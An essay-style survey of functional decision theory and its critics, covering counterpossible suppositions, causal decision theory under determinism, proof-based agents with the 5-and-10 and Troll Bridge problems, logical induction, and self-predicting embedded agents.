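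Schwarz's second worry is that an impossible supposition may leave the agent with numbers that are no longer probabilities. Let A be the false claim that her function returns "both boxes", and let P* be her probabilities after she supposes A. Presumably she is still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, T. But T entails that A is false, and a claim is always at least as probable as anything that entails it. So:

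- P*(A) = 1, because she is supposing A
- P*(not A) = 1, because P*(T) = 1 and T entails not A

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but here they add up to 2. Expected utilities based on such numbers are useless. If box B is certain to be full and also certain to be empty, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, although the boxes hold at most $1,001,000.

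This also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT as well as CDT. Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. Schwarz objects that the theorem requires suppositions to leave probabilities coherent. It also requires an act to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it, and that requirement is not met in the blackmail case.

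Demski responds to the second worry with logical induction, the method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that he used in his work on choosing policies early. It keeps many virtues of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. Demski thinks this substantially answers the worry about coherence, but he grants that it doesn't provide the counterfactuals FDT requires. So far it has yielded only a way of conditioning on logical claims, which is closer to EDT and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

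The third worry is about what else changes. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but "FDT returns A for problem P" is not about any time or place. Say FDT actually returns B for P and B′ for a different problem P′. If we suppose that it returns A for P, does it still return B′ for P′?

Suppose an agent who follows FDT can take $10 or $11, and a rival who also follows FDT is deciding whether to bid against her at an auction. FDT returns "bid" for the rival's problem, and his bid will cost her $500. To evaluate taking the $10, she supposes that FDT returns "$10" for her problem. If this supposition also changed what FDT returns for the rival's problem, so that he stayed at home, she would take the $10. As Schwarz says, she would then be choosing one act because of the advantages of a different act in a different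 problem.

The printed formula avoids this result by having a separate variable for each input. In the transparent Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares change what the function returns on seeing a full box but not what it returns on seeing an empty one. This is sensible, but they give no general reason why the outputs should be independent, and the approach is hard to apply when inputs are nearly the same. A reader of Schwarz's post imagined three identical autopilots that control an aircraft by majority vote, many times a second. When one of them supposes a different command, it has to suppose that the other two change with it, because changing its vote alone would make no difference. But if it also supposes that all three gave different commands a moment ago, when conditions were almost identical, the supposition conflicts with the instrument readings. Schwarz thought FDT's way of evaluating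 options was crazy, but he didn't think FDT would crash the plane.

### Whichever algorithm she has

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that most agents don't need to suppose that a computation gives an output it does not give. He favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 7, and someone says her brother would have won if the winning number had been even. She is supposing something impossible if she means that 7 itself had been even, but something possible if she means that an even number had been drawn. "If the agent's decision algorithm returned 'both boxes'" has the same two readings. On the *de re* reading, it is about the particular function the agent actually uses, which makes it a counterpossible. On the *de dicto* reading, it is about whichever function she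 might have used, and the supposition is contingent because she could have been someone who decides differently.

Schwarz had made a similar suggestion in 2018. He saw no reason why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in the problem at hand, even if such agents don't follow FDT.

Kocurek thinks the contingent reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. If the agent had used an algorithm that takes one box, the predictor would probably have noticed and put the million in box B. If she had used an algorithm that refrains from smoking, she would have been just as likely to have the lesion. This reading also suits people better, because they don't know which function describes how they decide. The question of what would happen if some function f had a different output matters only to someone who is certain that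 f is hers.

The contingent reading removes the first two of Schwarz's worries, since it involves no false mathematics, but it doesn't remove the third. Someone with a different algorithm for Newcomb's problem might well decide other things differently too, and the agent still has to specify which other decisions would change.

Kocurek's reading also gives up something that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, which is for subjunctive dependence to hold even between calculators with no common history. They considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, and concluded that it would save no trouble. The predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, so she would also have to imagine the forecast changing to match. On Kocurek's reading, the forecast would change if the predictor had studied the agent, because the predictor would have studied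 whatever algorithm she had. But suppose her partner in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a case Kocurek doesn't discuss, lives on the far side of the universe and came to reason in the same way independently. If she had used a different algorithm, her twin would still have used the old one, so the contingent supposition gives her no reason to cooperate.

The two readings come together for some agents. Let d be the function the agent actually uses, and let ∥ mean "on the supposition that". Kocurek calls the following condition Counterfactual Robustness:

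P(her function is d ∥ her function returns a) = P(her function is d ∥ d returns a) = 1

An agent who meets this condition remains certain that she uses d, whatever she supposes about its output. Given a few modest assumptions about how suppositions work, supposing that "her function" returns a is then the same as supposing that d returns a, which is impossible for all but one act. Kocurek says a person might meet the condition after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code.

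A machine can know that it runs d and still suppose that its makers had installed something else, just as someone who is certain that she was born in Leeds can consider what her life would have been like if she had been born in Paris. It needs the counterpossible, that d itself gives a different output, only if it also has some reason to keep d fixed. The distant twin supplies one, because supposing that d gives a different output is the only supposition that changes what every copy does, however the copies came about.

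### Three ways to reason about the impossible

For agents who do keep d fixed, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the logical words the agent uses from those the theorist uses to describe her.

Consider an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept "A or not A" unless there is a proof of one or the other. A theorist with ordinary logic can describe her beliefs without sharing her logic. Let ∧, ∨ and ¬ be "and", "or" and "not" as the agent uses them, and ∩, ∪ and − the theorist's versions. The intuitionist may give A ∨ ¬A a probability below 1, while P(A ∪ −A) is still 1. If an agent supposes a contradiction, then in the same way:

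- P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, in the agent's terms
- P*(A ∩ −A) = 0, in the theorist's terms

The axioms of probability are the theorist's, so they apply to the theorist's symbols. In Schwarz's example, the agent can give probability 1 to both "d returns both boxes" and "d does not return both boxes", using her own sense of "not". If A is "d returns both boxes", then −A, the theorist's denial of A, has probability 0, so the probabilities of A and −A still add up to 1.

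This shows that an agent can suppose something impossible without breaking the axioms. But it doesn't determine what else she should believe under that supposition. She needs to conclude that box B would be empty without also concluding that it would be full. Kocurek lists three families of theories that might help with this.

The first adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In Kocurek's *Hyperlogic*, such a model has a selection function that takes the worlds where the supposition holds and picks those closest to a given world, and some of these can be impossible. Because impossible worlds need not obey logic, "if d returned 'both boxes', box B would be empty" can be true while "if d returned 'both boxes', box B would be full" is false. But in some impossible worlds the agent's copy of d returns "both boxes" and the predictor's copy returns "one box". Levinstein and Soares require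 all copies to change together, so for FDT these worlds must count as further away than worlds where the copies agree, and the model doesn't ensure that they do.

Under the proposed Strangeness of Impossibility condition, which *Counterpossible Conditionals* discusses, every possible world is closer to a given possible world than any impossible world is. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates this condition. The agent's function returns "both boxes" in some possible worlds, those in which she uses a function other than d. If possible worlds are always closer, her supposition takes her to these worlds, and she stops being certain that she uses d.

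The second family extends causal graphs to facts that could not have been otherwise, with arrows running from each fact to the facts it explains. It is the closest to FDT's own formula. Changing the node for d's output changes the act and the forecast but not the arithmetic further up the graph, so box B is empty and atoms still exist. The arrows are hard to find. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has done the same for logical ones. Experimenters can't change the result of a sum to see what depends on it, as they can switch a lamp on and off.

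Demski points out that CDT also takes its graph as given, and he isn't sure that its arrows are easier to learn. A robot that keeps playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see that the other player's moves always match its own. He thinks the robot might more easily infer that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers and are causally independent. But a perfect match is by itself only a correlation, which FDT is supposed to distinguish from real dependence. Demski himself says that arrows learned this way would be an "unprincipled accident".

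Theories in the third family reinterpret words. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* treats suppositions against logic as shifts in the meaning of the logical vocabulary. Similarly, if we use "fish" for every animal shaped for swimming, whales are fish, though they behave just as they actually do. To evaluate a counterpossible, one looks for combinations of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the rest is true there too. This method gives the same logic as impossible worlds for simple languages, but not for richer ones. Kocurek thinks it also explains how people can know which counterpossibles are true, since they can consider other ways of using words.

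It is less clear how this helps someone in front of Newcomb's boxes. Using "d" or "returns" differently doesn't empty a box, so the agent also has to consider a world with a different forecast, and the method doesn't determine which one. Kocurek accepts that context settles which combinations are reasonable and that "in a sense" the problem lingers. He suspects that no single graph or ranking of worlds works everywhere, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones earn them the most utility in typical situations. This could work in practice, but a critic of FDT would ask how the training measures success.

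### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Demski said the difficulty would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it. In 2019 he thought that none could, because physics is mathematics. If the laws of nature and the state of the universe determine what an agent does, her act is as much the result of a calculation as the output of d is. A follower of CDT who supposes that she acts differently then also supposes a mathematical falsehood. Demski added that a follower of CDT should be able to make decisions even if she accepts the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure.

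Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that any objection to "controlling" one's function applies equally to controlling one's act, because a deterministic agent can take only one act, just as a function can have only one output. Soares and Fallenstein had argued earlier, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents embedded in their environments needs counterpossibles.

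A commenter objected that CDT has a simpler option. Imagine a universe consisting of one number that starts at 1 and doubles at each step, so that it is 8 after three steps. If it had been 10 after three steps, it would have been 20 after four. To get this answer, one sets the state to 10 and applies the rule from there. This breaks the rule at one moment, which may cause other trouble, but it doesn't require supposing that 2 × 2 × 2 = 10. Demski agreed and said he no longer endorsed his argument, because one has to say more than "physics is math" to show that CDT needs logical counterfactuals.

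Schwarz also denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT imagine their act changing while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when you consider taking one box, you imagine a situation in which your decision function returns "one box". He adds that the versions of CDT by David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't appeal to impossible propositions.

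This seems right if "your decision function" means whichever function you have, a reading Kocurek also uses to defend most users of FDT. An agent who keeps d fixed can't imagine the situation Schwarz describes without changing the output of d. But if she follows CDT, she can suppose that d returns "both boxes" and that her arm picks up only one because of faulty wiring. This supposition is not contradictory, though it is a strange way to think about a choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to complain about it.

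Demski thinks EDT also has a problem when an agent can prove what she will do. The probability of an outcome o given an action a is ordinarily P(o and a) divided by P(a). If she is certain that she won't do a, this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a follower of EDT who is certain she will take a $1 bill can't consider taking the $100 bill instead, and so takes the $1. Schwarz answers that many philosophers deny that such conditional probabilities are always undefined. Even if they are, he says, nobody has explained why an agent should prefer an option with a defined value to one without. EDT needs some rule for these cases, but it isn't obvious that the rule has to involve counterpossibles.

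### Bets on the past and on the laws

Philosophers have separately asked whether CDT works under determinism. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if you had chosen differently under deterministic laws, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. Philosophers can use this to construct counterexamples to CDT.

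*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes one such case. Suzie believes that she is free to take either of two bets, and also that past events have already determined which one she takes. Both are bets on P, the claim that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

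Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and Suzie can't affect what happened yesterday, so CDT apparently recommends Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's state caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. She also knows that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

Bets on the laws themselves cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent must affirm or deny L, a complete set of deterministic laws, and gets $1 if she is right. On the version of the standard theory that keeps the past fixed, if L is true and she had chosen differently, L would have been broken. This gives:

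| | L is true and she will affirm it | L is true and she will deny it | L is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Deny L | $1 | $0 | $1 |

In the first column, denying L also earns $1, because L would have been false if she had denied it. Denying L is never worse and is better if L is false, so CDT tells her to deny it unless she is completely certain that it is true. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Williamson who gave the whale example) and Sandgren say that CDT as it stands would tell you to deny Newtonian physics no matter how confident you were in it. They blame the standard way of evaluating counterfactuals, not CDT itself. Umeå University's 2020 announcement of a talk on the same work, *Law Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, lists three possible defences of CDT, one of which uses impossible worlds.

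So CDT has difficulty with acts that could not have happened. But the difficulty arises in rather special bets, and it comes from worlds that are consistent, in which a law fails briefly or the past was slightly different. An agent who follows FDT and keeps d fixed has a consistent world to consider for only one output, even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose that agents should distinguish the counterfactuals that matter to a choice from those that don't. Suzie might ignore, for example, what would happen if she took Bet 2 when yesterday's state was going to make her take Bet 1. She would then compare losing $1 with winning $1, and take Bet 2. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks the proposal handles these bets well but doubts that it can still recommend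 taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, for example, an agent who ignores every case in which the forecast is wrong compares one box with $1,000,000 and two boxes with $1,000. A follower of CDT would then take one box, as FDT recommends, without supposing any false mathematics.

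## Agents that reason by proof about their own choices

FDT requires an agent to suppose that her function returns something it does not return, and nobody has told her how. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried to replace these suppositions with ordinary mathematical statements. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, treats the universe as a program, U(), that returns a utility. The agent is a smaller program, A(), that runs somewhere inside U() and returns an act. It has the source code of both programs, and for each act a it looks for a proof of a sentence of this form:

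A() = a → U() = u

The agent then takes the act with the highest u. The proofs are usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The arrow is the logician's "if", so "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The agent therefore doesn't need a theory of impossible worlds.

In Newcomb's problem, U() runs A() once to make the forecast and again to get the choice. One can prove from the code of U() alone that if A() returns "one box", the utility is $1,000,000, and that if it returns "both boxes", the utility is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, although nobody has drawn an arrow from its function to the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the proofs identify the agent's copies, wherever they are in the environment. When a blackmailer has a copy of its code, for example, such an agent can prove that if it refuses to pay, the copy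 refuses too and the threat never comes, so it refuses.

The arrow is too easy to satisfy, because if the agent doesn't take act a, then "A() = a → U() = u" is true for every u. Researchers call such sentences spurious counterfactuals, and an agent may act on one that it finds before the sensible counterfactual.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and whose utility is whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of any sentence of this form in which x is greater than y:

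(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find nothing and take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect to be able to prove, for any sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, this is possible only when P itself is provable. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

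□(□P → P) → □P

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is consistent. So if one can prove a system's consistency within that system, one can also prove in it that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". One can argue as follows within PA:

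1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take $10, and an arrow with a false first part is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the $5. The claim that it would get nothing for taking $10 looks false, but the agent has made it true by acting on it. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

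Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and time. The same kind of reasoning can also help agents cooperate. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both cooperate.

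An online post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the agent in such examples isn't trying to maximize anything, because its designer has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making $5 the response to finding a proof and $10 the default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about the consequences of its acts and take the better act. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, whereas sensible proofs do.

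The objection is fair to the simpler example, but Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the same mistake for an agent that does try to maximize. For each act, this agent checks the possible utilities in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove. Suppose it knows that it will check $0 before $10 for the $10 bill. If it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then it is provable that it doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is provable too. The agent finds that proof before it checks "if it takes the $10, it gets $10", and it takes the $5. Thus, if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof that it takes the $5.

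Making the agent a little unsure of itself often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe a robot that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects disaster on the right, because a damaged robot would do other crazy things too. If this expectation is why it always goes left, it is making a mistake, even though all its probabilities are well defined.

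Someone outside the problem can answer easily by putting a different program in the agent's place and seeing what U() returns. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could evaluate its acts in this way too. But this method requires knowing which parts of the universe to replace, and the agent was supposed to discover that for itself, including where any hard-to-recognize copies of it are.

### Acting against a proof

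Nesov proposed a repair that people call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing any utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately.

Suppose an agent with this rule faces Newcomb's problem, and its proof system contains proofs both that taking one box yields $42 and that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take one box, so the system can also prove that it doesn't. The rule then makes the agent take one box, so the system has proved something false. This can't happen if the system proves only truths. The agent then finds only the sensible values, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and takes one box.

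The rule partly answers Schwarz's worry that anything follows from a false claim about a function's output. For each act open to the agent, PA can't prove that the agent won't take it, so supposing that it does leads to no contradiction in PA. As Slepnev puts it, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". But this works only because the agent reasons in a system too weak to settle what it will do. The agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and therefore whether any given sentence has a proof. Slepnev was trying to define a good choice rather than write a program that anyone could run.

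Benson-Tilsen shows that, for his class of agents, playing chicken or a close equivalent is the only search strategy that guarantees the best act. He still finds the strategy unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the strategy if it could edit its code.

A later version, modal UDT, gets the same protection from the order of its search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent starts with the $10 outcome. If it found a proof that taking $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so a sound system contains no such proof. It finds a proof that taking $10 yields $10, and takes the $10.

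The name comes from provability logic, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, is a modal logic for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about provability. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to translate an agent's code into this logic. Suppose the universe returns 10 if the agent takes the first of two acts, and 5 otherwise. Let A stand for "the agent takes the first act" and G for "the universe returns 10". The agent takes the first act exactly when it can prove that doing so yields 10, and the second act otherwise. This gives two equations:

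- A ↔ □(A → G)
- G ↔ A

Replacing G with A in the first equation gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since "A → A" is always provable, A is true, and the agent takes the first act. More generally, if a definition refers to itself only inside boxes, researchers can calculate its solution, and so can work out what such an agent does without an oracle.

Modal UDT is protected only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine applying a proof search of this kind to a program that always outputs "low", when "high", "medium" and "low" would be worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output "medium", and therefore also that if it did, it would get 3. The search may therefore pick "medium" as the program's best option. They also ask whether a rock with "low" written on it would count as an agent.

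### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post about results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which agents with these repairs still fail. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading through the stream is worth 0, and dying in an explosion is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, this means the troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians think PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

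The agent takes the act with the highest provable utility, and wades if it can't prove anything good about the bridge. The following argument is available within PA:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that it is provable that crossing yields −10.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields something better, such as 10.
4. Tracing the agent's program also gives a proof that it crosses, so it is provable that −10 = 10, and PA is inconsistent.
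5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
6. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

The agent wades, which is understandable for an agent that insists on proof, since by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that PA is consistent. But its reason seems wrong. It is certain that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure what would happen.

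An agent that weighs probabilities also fails to cross, even when it thinks its logic is probably sound. If q is the chance that its logic is faulty, crossing is worth (1 − q) × 10 + q × (−10) = 10 − 20q, so it should cross whenever q is below 50%. In the probabilistic version, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if this exception, which is the chicken rule again, is what makes the agent cross. A similar argument using Löb's theorem leads the agent to expect −10 from crossing, however small it thinks q is. It would stay off the bridge even if the payoff from the explosion were only −0.000001.

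Experience doesn't help either. *Troll Bridge* says, without giving the proof for this case, that an agent that learns and sometimes explores at random can cross safely for a long time, but eventually finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops. An agent that learns only from rewards, without any logic, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

One reader thought the agent's refusal to cross was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is itself consistent, and only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency. The reply was that a chess player who wants to know whether a move is bad has to work out what follows from it, without assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move as insane when it seems insane only because she wouldn't make it. This seems right to me as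 a principle for evaluating options, but it doesn't by itself settle what the agent should expect on the bridge.

The agent stays off the bridge because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic, just as a follower of EDT in the smoking lesion problem refrains from smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion. *Troll Bridge* therefore suggests that proof-based decision theory is a version of EDT. In both, the agent adds the act to what it already knows and infers what the world would be like. FDT was supposed to avoid this by distinguishing what depends on the agent's output from what merely correlates with it. Dropping the chicken rule would block these arguments, but it would also let the spurious proofs back in, and those arise much more often than problems involving trolls.

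### An agent that can compute the forecast

Agent Simulates Predictor, Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, raises a different difficulty because the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before it chooses. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions, which use PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough to prove that PA is sound.

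In the first version, the predictor searches through all proofs in PA, while the agent can search only through ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't repeat the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly. So it proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

The second version swaps the two systems. The predictor now has a limited search through ZFC, and the agent has an unlimited one through PA. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can trace it and find out what is in box B:

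- If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. It looks for this outcome first, so it takes both.
- If the box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both.

The predictor can prove all of this, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reaches the same result for modal UDT with a more powerful oracle.

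A commenter suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes, because it can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent and so can't prove that the forecast is reliable. He still worried that the agent could prove that taking one box yields nothing but not that it yields $1,000,000. The agent computes the forecast and then treats it as a settled fact, much as a follower of CDT would. To get the million, it would have to choose its policy as if it had not yet done the computation, which requires logical updatelessness, and nobody knows how to define that.

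Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person exploits this weakness. She and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. Because the agent is the better predictor, it foresees this and writes 1, which leaves it with $1 to her $9.

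### Betting on unproved mathematics

Löb's theorem also made it hard for proof-based agents to trust their successors. Before approving a successor that acts on proofs, an agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the 2025 results of Demski and colleagues on versions of UDT that preserve their own design concern agents that maximize expected utility.

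Such an agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims that it has not yet proved or refuted. Logical induction supplies them by treating probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical sentence turns out to be true. The method sets the prices so that no trader in a broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices become more coherent over time and can reflect patterns in mathematics long before anyone proves them.

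An agent can then compare E[U ∣ A = 5] with E[U ∣ A = 10], where A is the output of its own program. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Garrabrant, shows that it can still take the $5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. These bets set the market prices, which the agent uses as its beliefs, so it takes the $5. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

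A commenter replied that an inductor modified to be certain of everything already proved would get this example right. But logical induction is meant for cases in which the agent can't prove what its acts lead to, and in those cases the probabilities it assigns to the results of acts it never takes are still unconstrained.

The agent could occasionally try each act at random, so that bets about the $10 are sometimes settled. It then learns to take the $10 almost every time. But random exploration misleads the agent in problems like Newcomb's. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability a predictor assigned to its taking the $5, and that the predictor knows exactly what the agent knows. If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105. When it explores and takes the $10, it gets about $110, because the predictor didn't predict the exploration. It learns that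 taking the $10 is always worth $5 more, switches to taking it, and ends up with about $10.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example. A security guard who steals once, on an unpredictable whim, may profit from it. But if stealing is her normal policy, an employer who is a good judge of character won't hire her. She can't learn the effect of that policy through exploration, which measures only the effect of stealing on a whim.

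Logical induction therefore yields EDT's conditional and not the one FDT needs. Its market prices reflect whatever correlates with the agent's output, whether or not it depends on that output. They also can't provide an updateless starting point for mathematics, because a logical inductor's beliefs aren't a fixed prior updated on evidence, so the agent has no prior to go back to.

### Agents that predict themselves

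*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses no logical counterfactuals. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not part of the environments it considers, so the paper introduces agents that consider whole universes containing them and predict their own acts along with everything else. To evaluate an act, these agents condition on taking it, as EDT agents do.

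An agent's act can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues measure this with a "degree of functional similarity" between the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which may contain other agents:

S = log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Here w is the prior probability. S is 0 if the two are independent, and positive if they are more likely to occur together than separately. For example, suppose an agent gives a 50% chance that it will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a 50% chance that its partner will, and a 45% chance that both will. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8, and if the agent cooperates, the chance that its partner does is 90%. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, it compares:

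- Cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Defect: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent whose prior favours simplicity cooperates with a partner that runs the same function, without being told that they share it. A universe in which two agents share code has a shorter description than one in which they don't, so the prior already favours such universes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff-type prior they consider links policies and environments in this way, and that there is no upper limit on how similar the two can be.

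Meulemans and colleagues also solve a problem about mutual prediction. If two agents model each other, each has to allow for universes containing an agent that models it, and adding those universes changes what both agents do. They prove that there is a predictor whose forecasts remain consistent even in universes whose agents use it. The predictor is an idealized oracle, but they suggest that neural networks trained on interacting agents could be a practical counterpart.

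The drawback is that these agents use EDT's conditional instead of FDT's. Conditional probabilities are undefined for acts with probability 0, and for part of their analysis Meulemans and colleagues consider only universes in which every act has some chance of occurring. The guarantee that predictions become accurate covers only what the agent goes on to observe, so the agent may still have false beliefs about acts it never takes, like the agent whose rich trader kept it from the $10. Like other EDT agents, it would also pay the sender of the termite letter and refuse to pay Omega after tails.

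## When two systems count as making the same decision

Meulemans and colleagues use an agent's prior to determine how similar another agent is to it. FDT needs a stricter criterion. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes FDT as saying that an agent should choose the output of her algorithm that has the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". To do this, she has to know which things in the world are instances of her algorithm and which merely tend to match what she does.

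### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as linking systems that compute the same function, and also anything those systems affect. Suppose a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays. If the sum had been different, she would have written something else, so her note depends on the sum even though she didn't calculate it. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

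| Pair | Does one cause the other? | Do both depend on the same function? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator's display and the scribe's note | Yes | Yes |
| The displays of two distant calculators doing the same sum | No | Yes |
| The colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink | No | No |

Let E be an event such as "box B is full", and let a be one of the agent's options. Each standard theory, and FDT, has its own test of whether E is relevant to her choice:

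- Correlation (EDT): P(E ∣ act = a) differs between options.
- Causation (CDT): P(E ∣ do(act = a)) differs between options.
- Subjunctive dependence (FDT): P(E ∣ do(output = a)) differs between options.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the correlational probability of a full box is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The causal probability is the same for both options. The subjunctive probabilities are also 0.99 and 0.01 if the predictor used a model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, only the agent's act depends on her decision function, so the subjunctive probabilities are the same as the causal ones.

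A predictor doesn't quite fit the definition, because she need not compute the agent's function herself. Yudkowsky and Soares say she has an accurate representation of it, which could be a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. If the representation has errors, the connection weakens but remains, just as one working calculator is a good guide to another even though a cosmic ray might strike either. They don't say how accurate a representation must be to count.

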